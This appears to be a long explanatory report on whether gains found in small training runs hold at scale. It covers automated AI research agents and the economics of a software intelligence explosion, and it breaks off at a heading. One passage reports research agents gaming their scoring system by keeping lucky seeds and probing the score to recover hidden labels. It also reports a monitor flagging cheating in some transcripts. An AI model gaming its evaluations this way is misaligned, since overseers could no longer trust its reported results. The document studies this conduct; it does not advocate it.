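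In a layer of width n, each output is a weighted sum of n inputs. An optimizer such as AdamW changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η. These changes align with the inputs, so their effects add up, and one update changes each output in proportion to η·n. At a fixed learning rate, the outputs of a layer twice as wide change twice as much per update, and training may become unstable.

μP makes the learning rate of such layers proportional to 1/n, which keeps the change the same size. It sets the initial weights and the output layer by similar reasoning. If the best learning rate at a width of 256 is 0.008, the rule gives 0.0005 at a width of 4,096, without any search at the larger size.

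Larger runs differ in more than width. Delphi used an extended form of μP along with a correction for training length, which multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest Delphi run, with 600 billion tokens, this correction alone reduces the learning rate to about a fifth of its uncorrected value.

Another approach is to find the best settings at several small sizes and fit a trend. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives the rule for Marin's largest model:

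learning rate = 0.0876 · tokens^(−0.346) · width^(−0.345) · √(tokens per batch)

With 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and batches of 46.1 million tokens, the rule gives a learning rate of about 0.00076 for the parameters trained with Adam and 13/3 times that for those trained with a version of Muon. The learning rate falls much more slowly with width under this rule than under μP. The two rules are compatible because Marin's optimizer also holds most weight matrices at a fixed overall size, which changes how the best learning rate depends on width. But using either rule with the other set-up would mistune the larger models. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this kind of error made Muon's advantage appear to shrink.

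Fitted trends can also curve on logarithmic axes, as *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found for the best learning rate. Extrapolating to longer training worked better than extrapolating to larger models, and errors in the predicted rate directly increased the training compute needed. *ArchSpace* therefore recommends starting a search from the predicted settings and choosing the final ones by measured loss. Transfer rules make this search smaller, but a researcher who can't run any search at full size has to accept some error.

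### A test on a question with a known answer

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on the question of whether Transformers should use post-normalization, as the original did, or pre-normalization, as current ones do. Researchers had taken years to settle this, and early experiments gave mixed results. In 2019, Nguyen and Salazar found that pre-normalization was better in most settings but that post-normalization was better for machine translation with plenty of data.

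The team tested 128 random combinations of hyperparameters for pre-normalization at each of three sizes: 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. For post-normalization, which is harder to tune, they tested about 500 at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. They fitted scaling laws to the results from the two smaller sizes and checked them at the largest. Together, the runs took about as much compute as five runs with a billion parameters.

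Pre-normalization scaled better than post-normalization over the tested range, and its good settings were much easier to find. Beyond that range, the fitted curves implied that post-normalization would eventually overtake it if each design was assumed to have its own irreducible loss, but that pre-normalization would stay ahead if both were assumed to share one.

The irreducible loss is hard to estimate from small runs because their reducible loss is so large. In a separate check, Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to independent samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger scales because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. Comparing two designs by long extrapolation therefore comes down to comparing two poorly known constants. They recommend trusting the comparison most near the data and also checking whether each design gets easier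 to tune with size. This led them to the answer that developers had already reached, which is encouraging, but they knew that answer beforehand, as Porian and colleagues did when they corrected Kaplan's rule.

### Choosing datasets with small models

Researchers have tested small-scale choices more systematically for datasets. Developers rarely train a second large model on the alternative data, so a successful large model doesn't show that they chose the best data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained the alternatives too, using 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. They trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter.

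They then took every pair of datasets and tested whether results from small models would have correctly predicted which dataset gave the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by the average score on the ten OLMES benchmarks. Predictions from 150-million-parameter models, which used about 2% of the target compute, were right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 80% figure counts all mistakes equally, although choosing wrongly between two nearly equal datasets does little harm.

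Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves to several model sizes and extrapolating, and none made better decisions than experiments at a single small size with the same total compute. In principle, only the fitted curves can detect when a dataset that does worse at small sizes will do better at large ones, and the trends for different datasets did often cross. But extrapolation also magnifies noise, which seems to have cancelled the benefit of knowing the slope over this fairly short range.

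The accuracy of predictions depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models could predict how datasets would rank on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with 100,000 times less compute than the target run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions better than chance came from partly trained versions of the target model itself. A benchmark works well for prediction if its scores vary little between random seeds or a lot between datasets.

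Replacing the score with a smoother measure, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer, can help. A small model may answer every coding problem wrongly, but this probability still rises with better data. With this measure, small models predicted the better dataset for two coding benchmarks about 80% of the time, up from close to chance. For MMLU and several other benchmarks, predictions from models trained with 0.01% of the target compute were correct more than 80% of the time. The method did not work for two mathematics benchmarks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the losses of individual tokens. The network forecasts benchmark scores better than a standard curve fitted to the average loss.

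*DataDecide* used the same learning rate and batch size for every dataset at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that developers tune the final model's settings to its dataset, so a small test should find the data that works best after tuning. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM-Baseline and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. DCLM-Baseline did better at one ordinary learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one.

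The team then ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the rankings with those from larger models, which they tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 when they used rates below 0.0001. The team recommends rates of about 0.00001 to 0.000001, ten to a hundred times lower than usual.

A short calculation shows why this could work. If η is the learning rate, g the gradient on the training data, v the gradient on the test text and H the curvature of the test loss, one update changes the test loss by about

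−η·(v·g) + (η²/2)·(g·H·g)

The η term measures how well the dataset's gradient points towards lower test loss. The η² term depends on curvature and can reverse the ranking of two datasets. As η shrinks, the η² term shrinks much faster than the η term and soon becomes negligible.

The two papers report their results differently but roughly agree about ordinary practice, though they used different datasets and measures of quality. If the datasets' scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.75 means ranking about 78% of pairs correctly, close to the 80% in *DataDecide*. Under the same assumption, a correlation of 0.92 means about 88%, so the lower learning rate would remove nearly half of the mistakes.

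The method probably cannot predict what happens when text runs out or when a larger model can make use of poor documents. A model trained at a tiny learning rate learns too little to show either effect, and its results mostly reflect how closely a dataset resembles the test text. The small runs would therefore likely rank raw web text last at every size and fail to predict the reversal that Mohri and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues tested only single passes through the data and models of up to 1 billion parameters.

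Developers still make large decisions this way. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team behind a recent large Marin run divided its text into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team ran just over 1,000 small experiments with different proportions of these groups and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark scores from the mixture. Such a search covers far more mixtures than anyone could test at full size, but it assumes that the best mixture for a small model is also good for a large one.

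Lourie and colleagues are cautious about extending their method to changes in the data. When the data stays the same, models with equal loss usually have equal abilities, so loss is enough to compare two designs. This no longer holds when the data changes, so researchers have to rely on noisier benchmarks.

### Whether theory has picked winners

If a theory predicted idea B's slope, nobody would need to measure it, and a single small test would be enough. Theory has come closest to this for training settings. The derivation behind μP predicts how the learning rate should change with width before anyone trains the wider model. Wang and colleagues also derived an upper limit for a "tiny" learning rate, and the limits they calculated fell within the range that worked in their experiments.

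Simple arithmetic can also predict a slope when the mechanism is clear, as it could for the memory saved by multi-query attention. Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula similarly gives the efficiency lost by following Kaplan's rule at any compute budget. These predictions work because someone has already identified what limits the model, so they offer little help with a new design whose benefits nobody understands yet.

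General theories of scaling have a weaker record. Many, including those by Bahri, Michaud and their colleagues that Gundlach and colleagues cite, attribute scaling exponents mainly to the structure of the data. That could explain why so many changes to the Transformer leave the exponent almost unchanged. But a theory in which only the data matters can't predict which of two architectures will scale better on the same text, so it would not have predicted the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. A researcher who believed in a universal exponent would also have dismissed idea B after its first test, expecting its gain never to grow.

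Theory often comes after the experiments. Baevski and Auli used pre-normalization in 2018, and Xiong and colleagues mostly settled the case for it in 2020 by showing mathematically that it gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training. Even then, the result probably saved others from testing it at great expense. Mohri and colleagues likewise describe their linear model of data filtering as an explanation after the fact.

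The research on data contains one better example. In 2024, Cheng and others (not the reinforcement-learning team mentioned earlier) argued from theoretical models that cleaning data helps when a model can't represent the noise, but that a sufficiently capable model does better without the cleaning. Mohri and colleagues later found this pattern in language models. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change, but not the budget at which raw text would overtake filtered text, which is what a developer needs to know.

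Other predictions have conflicted with the evidence. Ramani and Jain predict from a simplified network that Muon's advantage grows with model size, but neither Wen and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues found this. Theory has helped researchers set hyperparameters and choose which trends to look for, but there is little sign that it can replace testing a new architecture or optimizer at large scale.

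### What judgement can add

Where neither measurements nor theory can rule out a bend, the researcher has to judge how likely one is. Suppose B's gain either keeps growing up to 10^25 FLOPs or stops growing at 10^21. Choosing B gives a gain of 3.2 in the first case and 1.27 in the second, compared with 1.5 for A. If the researcher averages the logarithms of the gains, B is the better choice when the chance that its gain keeps growing is above about 18%. A rough judgement would be enough here, because the possible loss is small. If B could also make a frontier run fail completely, the researcher would need much more confidence to choose it.

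Researchers might be able to estimate this probability from experience with other ideas, but not from more small runs of B. A researcher who had followed 50 ideas from small runs to large ones would know how often trends like B's continued. Few people outside the largest companies have such a record.

Experts may not judge these things well. Researchers accepted Kaplan's rule for two years, and the ones Forethought interviewed disagreed widely about how much smaller experiments could speed up their work. Neither case measures how often experts pick the better of two ideas. To measure that, experts would have to record their choices before the runs and compare them with the results, as Marin does with its fitted curves.

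Well-measured projects also rely on judgment. Marin had fitted curves for its largest model, yet Dial describes the design as the product of "judgment calls" as well as experiments. The model combines more than a dozen unusual components, so testing every combination at several compute budgets would be impractical.

AI models can learn some of this from records of past runs. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a run's final loss from its full configuration, including the optimizer, learning rate and batch size. The network predicts a correction to an ordinary scaling law. Its loss predictions tended to be too high at about 1.07 billion parameters, the largest size it had to extrapolate to, partly because the scaling law's own predictions were too high. The network also predicted that larger models with relatively little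 data should use a higher learning rate, which the paper suggests may reflect a lack of variety in the records used to train it.

A predictor of this kind could reduce the number of runs needed to tune a familiar method. It is less suited to judging a new method, because the records contain no runs of it and few runs of any method at the training budgets where its scaling trend might change.

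## What automated researchers have found with small experiments

AI systems can now run training experiments themselves. An automated researcher edits the code that trains a model, starts a short run and uses the result to decide what to try next. It can test hundreds of ideas in a few days, but mostly on small models, so the value of its discoveries depends on whether they still help at larger scale.

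### The loop

Autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in March 2026, is about the simplest system of this kind. The website Garry's List describes its three files. One prepares the data and never changes. Another contains about 630 lines of code for a small GPT model, its optimizer and its training loop, and the agent can edit it freely. The third holds a human's written instructions. The agent repeats four steps:

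1. Change the training code.
2. Train the model for five minutes.
3. Measure the loss, in bits per byte, on text kept out of training.
4. Keep the change if the loss fell, and undo it otherwise.

Five minutes on an H100 provides roughly 10^17 FLOPs, and the agent can finish about a hundred such runs overnight.

*Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a 10.5-hour session in which an agent lowered the loss by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, from 524,000 to 262,000 tokens. Each training run lasted only five minutes, and smaller batches allow more parameter updates in that time. This gain probably comes from the time limit and would not carry over to large runs, which have time for plenty of updates. The limit also makes the results specific to one kind of machine, since a faster GPU would fit more training into five minutes.

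### What a single small test selects

A loop like this keeps whatever helps at one compute budget. In the invented example at the start, a loop running at 10^16 FLOPs would rank the crossing line first among the four changes and reject the steeper line, even though at 10^23 FLOPs the crossing line is the worst and the steeper line is the best.

Luck also affects which changes the loop keeps. Suppose an agent tests 100 changes that do nothing, and the loss varies randomly from run to run. On average, about four of the changes will set a record low loss and stay in the code. The final record will look better than the starting point by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. By then the agent will also miss many small, real improvements, because each has to beat the luckiest earlier run. Garry's List shows an autoresearch run that kept 15 of 83 changes. Luck alone would explain about four,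 so most of the 15 probably helped at that scale.

Testing each idea at both 10^16 and 10^18 FLOPs would show which gains grow and rank the four changes correctly, but the larger test takes 100 times as much compute. With 10^20 FLOPs in total, an agent could test 10,000 ideas at the smaller size only, or 99 at both sizes.

If the agent ran larger tests only on the ideas that won at small scale, as companies usually do, it would never run one on the change with the steeper line. To find that change, it would also have to retest some of the ideas it had rejected. It could spend half the budget on 5,000 small tests and half on 50 larger ones, reserving some of the 50 for a random sample of rejected ideas.

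### Four projects and their larger tests

Besides autoresearch, three projects give detailed public results. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-Arch, a system that designs new architectures. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested whether agents could reproduce known ways to train a small model faster. At Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one's judgements. (This is not the Wen team that compared optimizers.)

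| Project | Search | Larger test | Result of the larger test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoresearch | About 700 short runs of a 12-layer model | 24-layer model | Training took 11% less time |
| ASI-Arch | 1,773 runs with 20 million parameters, 1.2 × 10^17 FLOPs each | 1.3 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs | Best design scored 0.97 points above the baseline |
| Speedrunning benchmark | 19 tasks with a 124-million-parameter model | None | None |
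| Claude agents at Anthropic | 800 agent-hours, mostly training a 4-billion-parameter model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain of 0.5 points, within the noise |

### Tuning and speed records

The autoresearch result in the table comes from a two-day run that Fortune (2026) describes. The agent found 20 changes that helped the smaller model, and Karpathy applied all of them to the larger one. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal (2026), the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That is a 1.12x speedup, or an average of about 0.6% per change.

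Two of the changes corrected omissions in code that skilled people had been tuning for months. The attention calculation lacked a scaling factor, and one set of embeddings had no regularization. These corrections seem more likely than the smaller batch to help at other sizes, but a developer whose code has no such omissions would gain nothing from them. Doubling the number of layers is also a short extrapolation.

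The speedrunning benchmark is based on a public competition to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. Zhao and colleagues gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next. Without hints, the agents recovered less than 20% of the human speedup on average. With pseudocode, a description and a short paper explaining the change, the best agent recovered about 46%.

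Progress also did not accumulate. When an agent had to build on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third.

Those agents used models from early 2025, and newer ones do far better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models in a version of the competition limited to the optimizer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record in 8.7 days, but only about 40% in the first 24 hours. Opus 5 came second, with 53.6%.

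Improvements found in this competition can matter at scale. Zhao and colleagues point out that Muon came out of it, although people rather than agents discovered Muon. If an agent matches the human record, its training data may also have included some of the winning ideas.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tried to rule out prior knowledge by choosing a training technique the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had to find something equally good on their own. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This early result covers only one technique, but the contrast with the speedrun suggests that agents are much better at improving a known recipe than at inventing a new method.

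### New architectures from ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch designs linear attention mechanisms, which replace the Transformer's growing record of earlier tokens with a memory of fixed size. According to *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), existing designs differ mainly in what this memory stores and how they update and read it, so there are many combinations to try. One agent proposes a design and writes the code, a second trains the model and fixes errors, and a third analyses the result to inform the next attempt. Each design's score combines its loss, its benchmark results and a quality rating from another model.

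In the first test, 1,350 of the 1,773 designs outperformed the baseline, an existing design called DeltaNet. The researchers trained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, where 105 passed, and then trained five at 1.3 billion.

These five designs beat DeltaNet's average benchmark score of 51.04 by between 0.07 and 0.97 points. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat it by 0.34. Noise may account for much of such small differences. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original despite having a lower perplexity. Perplexity is somewhat stronger evidence for the new designs. On Wikipedia text, the best of the five reached 15.77, compared with 17.00 for DeltaNet and 16.66 for Mamba2.

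Every design trained on the same number of tokens, but the new ones trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used considerably more memory. In the same time, DeltaNet could have trained on 1.2 to 1.5 times as much text, which would have reduced the new designs' advantage and might have removed it for some. The table therefore shows that the gain persisted when compute per run increased a thousandfold, but not how large the gain is at equal compute.

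Xu and colleagues found that the number of successful designs rose almost in proportion to the number of experiments, and concluded that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. But they counted any design that passed a fixed threshold as a success, so the count would keep rising even if every new success were a variation on the same idea and no better than the last.

Another language model judged that 52% of the design components came from published papers and 10% were original. Among the 105 successful designs, the original share was under 7%. These designs mostly combined gates and convolutions, both well-established components. When the system applied what it had learned to three other architectures at 340 million parameters, average scores rose by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points.

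ASI-Arch also filters out any architecture that performs worse than the baseline at 20 million parameters. A similar test in speech might have filtered out the Transformer, because LSTMs did better at small sizes.

### From small models to production

The agents at Anthropic studied how to train a strong student model to outperform a weaker teacher model that labels its training examples, some of them wrongly. The score is 0 if the student does no better than the teacher and 1 if it does as well as a student trained on correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

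Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method, which had scored 0.78 with the small models, estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong by comparing them with the student's own preferences. On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the method produced the 0.5-point gain in the table.

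This single failure does not show that scale was the cause, because the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. The researchers also suspect they measured the model's preferences badly, since they had asked it to choose between A and B in a single token, without reasoning first. The failure still shows that a method can depend on features of the models and data it was developed on. Of two methods the researchers tried on other small tasks, one worked for both mathematics and code, and the other only for mathematics.

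Good ideas can also fail when tested on small models. Methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed in the search, probably because the models were too weak to use them. The researchers think these methods might work on more capable models.

The agents also exploited the scoring system. Some trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. Agents that can check their scores without limit will probably find more false gains as they become more capable, so a separate final test will matter more.

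In a follow-up, Anthropic asked Claude to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on an early version of the much stronger Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts.

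The Opus result is weak evidence on whether discoveries transfer from small models, because Claude searched on the large model itself. That was practical because the winning method needed only about 2,000 training examples. A laboratory can repeat such a short fine-tuning run dozens of times on its best model, but it can't repeat pretraining that often.

### Reports from laboratories with large compute budgets

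Companies with more compute can let agents test ideas on models of several sizes, but they publish less about what the agents find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI systems doing research probably caused most of the acceleration.

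METR saw measurements of pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. So readers can't tell how much of the speedup came from better algorithms, or whether agents found any of those algorithms in small runs. Faster coding or better management of experiments could speed up research even if agents had no original ideas.

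The same question applies to the recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining progress that Cotra and Denain measured. The acceleration coincides with much better research agents, but larger runs, better data and human ideas could also have contributed.

OpenAI reports how well its agents perform individual tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives success rates of 46% for research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% for checking training runs. The agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. Monitoring a run and fixing its faults are useful in large-scale training, but these tasks don't test whether an agent can predict which gains from small experiments will hold at larger scale.

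METR's public tests suggest why agents may find it hard to predict the results of large training runs from small ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimization tasks, but were weaker where success is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A small training run gives an agent an exact score to improve, but choosing a score that predicts a large run is closer to the work the models did badly.

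### Whether data suits automated testing

Patel and Han traced more of the efficiency gains since 2019 to data than to model recipes. They report a comment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could have found many of these data improvements just by training on different datasets and comparing the results. If so, progress on data might speed up a lot once AI systems do the research.

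Changing a dataset rarely requires new model code, so an agent has fewer ways to break the experiment. In *DataDecide*, results from small models usually identified the better of two datasets. Among other methods, the agents at Anthropic found a data filter that checked whether each label fitted the patterns in the student's internal representations and kept the best half of the examples for training. This method scored 0.75. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) also made data preparation one of its system's three main tasks, alongside architectures and training algorithms.

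The comment applies less well to deciding how much data to keep, because the filters that work best in small runs are too strict for large ones unless the small runs also use a smaller pool of text. Nothing in a simple loop that only minimizes a score would lead it to shrink the pool.

An agent could also raise benchmark scores just by choosing text that resembles the questions. The agents at Anthropic quickly found shortcuts of this sort. On mathematics problems, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. An agent selecting pretraining data would therefore need tests it could not see during the search.

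Some data improvements also come from material that isn't in any existing collection, such as text that companies pay experts to write. Small experiments can help decide what to buy, but agents can't obtain this material just by running more experiments.

### Gains that public tests have not looked for

Automated researchers have tuned settings, corrected omissions, recombined known components and found fine-tuning methods for small models. They can also help people make code run faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. A short experiment can show whether any of these changes worked.

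No public test appears to have checked whether an agent can find a change that hurts small runs but helps large ones. The tests also don't report the compute-equivalent gain from the same discovery at several compute budgets, so it is unknown whether the gains from agents' discoveries tend to grow, shrink or stay constant with scale. ASI-Arch comes closest because it used three model sizes, but it used them to eliminate designs, not to measure a trend.

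Researchers could test this with questions whose answers are already known. They could give an agent Kaplan's original method and 10^20 FLOPs and see whether it finds the error, or let it compare dense and mixture-of-experts models at sizes where the ranking reverses. The agent would probably know these answers from its training data, so a fair test would need new examples. Someone would have to run the large experiments first to establish the answers.

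Some newer systems would be harder to test this way. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that inspects a nanochat model during training and changes the model's data, objective, update rule or architecture to help it learn what it is failing to learn. Because the agent tailors these changes to one network, they may not provide a fixed recipe for training a larger model. The agent would have to repeat its work during the large run, where a bad intervention could waste far more compute.

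## Research progress when training compute stops growing

AI researchers have worked with growing compute budgets for more than a decade. Budgets could stop growing if chips, electricity or money ran short, or if governments limited training runs. AI systems might also take over AI research and improve software much faster than companies can build data centres. If each improvement sped up the next without any growth in hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Scale-dependent gains are relevant to whether this can happen, because part of past progress relied on growing budgets.

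### A model of the feedback loop

Most analyses adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones built for the whole economy. If A is the efficiency of AI software and R is the research effort spent on improving it,

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and δ is a constant. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers what happens when AI systems supply the research effort. The amount of AI labour is the compute available to run them multiplied by their efficiency. With constant compute, R is therefore proportional to A, and

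growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Each improvement lets a company run more AI researchers but leaves them with harder problems. Growth speeds up if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average published estimates for three areas of AI and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. They assume that efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. The table starts from the same point and sets β to 1:

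| Returns to research (r) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 3.4 months | 11 days | 17 months |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 0.7 | 5.5 months | 29 months | 136 months |

The estimates are too uncertain for us to choose between these rows. In two of the three areas, the 90% intervals for r include values below 1. Even a high r would eventually fall as software approached physical limits. Ord also points out that the model includes growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence, so it may understate what could happen.

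### How growing budgets inflate the returns

Researchers estimate r from historical growth rates. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, at rates g_A and g_R on a logarithmic scale, the model implies that

r = g_A/g_R

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the log growth rate of research labour at 0.86 a year, which means research labour multiplies by about 2.4 each year. If training efficiency triples every year, its log growth rate, g_A, is 1.10. The ratio of the two rates, r, is then 1.28, which is enough for an intelligence explosion.

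If half of that 1.10 came from larger training runs, which made old inventions such as the Transformer more valuable, research itself would account for only 0.55, and r would be 0.64. Crediting researchers with the whole gain would make progress appear to accelerate when it would actually fade out. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this bias could affect existing estimates.

The correction is smaller for year-on-year comparisons. In the earlier example of an invented company, replacing the measured gain of 3.3 with the constant-budget gain of 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter, from 1.4 to just under 1.1.

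### Progress at 10^18 FLOPs

James Tillman's notes for Forethought use the November 2025 version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to compare progress with and without growth in training compute. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOPs, the same changes improved it only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so the rate without it would be far lower.

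This roughly halves the rate of progress, but the result depends on the choice of 10^18 FLOPs. The 21,400-fold gain is for the 2025 budget, which the paper puts at about 10^23 FLOPs. A developer who already had 10^23 FLOPs in 2017 and adopted the same inventions would also have gained 21,400-fold by 2025, with no growth in compute. Much of that gain would have come in a single step, with the Transformer.

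The comparison therefore doesn't show that research at today's largest budgets would go half as fast if those budgets stopped growing. Further progress would depend on new inventions, and we don't know how much those would help at that scale.

Tillman infers that progress at constant compute will be slower than past trends suggest, because part of those trends came from growing budgets. But Tillman also infers that past rates may be a poor guide in either direction, because each increase in compute makes it possible to find and use algorithms that were useless or undetectable at smaller scales. If budgets reached 10^32 FLOPs and then stopped growing, AI researchers might find many methods that nobody could have discovered at 10^27.

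The slowdown is better supported, because it follows from measured scaling laws, though these cover only small runs. Tillman's case for new pools relies partly on analogies, such as the abilities humans gained from what is largely a scaled-up primate brain. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is a more direct example, since it needs a model that sometimes succeeds. But one example can't show how many other methods would become usable with more compute. If the pools exist, a freeze might not slow progress at first, because researchers would have had little time to explore the newest pool. Progress would then slow as they used it up.

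### Compute for experiments

AI companies need compute to test ideas, train the final model and run any AI systems that do the research. A limit on one use would affect progress differently from a limit on another.

For experiments, the main issue is whether more thinking can replace them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a combination of research compute K and labour L:

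R = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets the importance of compute, and σ measures how easily labour can replace it. Research effort can keep growing with labour alone if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1 it approaches a ceiling, however many AI researchers are added.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour can easily replace each other.

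The answer reverses if useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs. For this case, Whitfill and Wu replaced K with the number of such experiments a company could run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, even as compute got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

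Neither estimate is strong. Both rely on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and on rough figures for wages and compute prices. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio changed over time, the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments in 2024 as for final training runs.

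More efficient software makes experiments and the final run more powerful in the same proportion, so it doesn't solve the near-frontier problem. Better extrapolation would help. If researchers could rely on runs a thousandth the size of the final one instead of a hundredth, the same compute would allow ten times as many useful experiments. But this would be a one-time improvement, and a continuing acceleration would need extrapolation to keep getting better. A company could also plan a smaller final run, but it would lose part of any gain that grows with scale.

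### Compute for the final training run

Even with unlimited experiments, the best available algorithms might need a larger final run to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability depends on algorithm quality A and training compute T:

capability = min(A, T) · T

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until T also grows. Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard limit, but a strongly scale-dependent method would behave somewhat like this.

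Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why past progress might make the problem look worse than it is. Companies expected their budgets to grow, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best in large runs. If budgets stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that make better use of the compute they have. Rapid progress in the GPT-2 speed competition is some evidence for this, although competitors started from a recipe with plenty of room for improvement.

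The same paper estimates whether AI-driven progress could currently sustain its own acceleration. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and makes three assumptions or estimates:

- The returns to research are about 1.
- A given proportional improvement in training efficiency raises the exponential of the index by about 6.5 times that proportion.
- Since early 2025, each extra point on the index has raised research productivity by at most about 9%.

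The product of the three is about 0.6, and self-sustaining acceleration needs more than 1. To reach 1, each point would have to raise productivity by about 15% rather than 9%. The 9% is already a high estimate, because it spreads a fourfold speedup reported by Anthropic's own staff over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues consider that speedup very likely overstated. But they also expect the effect of each point to keep growing as models improve.

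This calculation sets scale dependence aside. If constant training compute halved the returns to research, the threshold would rise from 15% to about 31%.

### Compute to run the AI researchers

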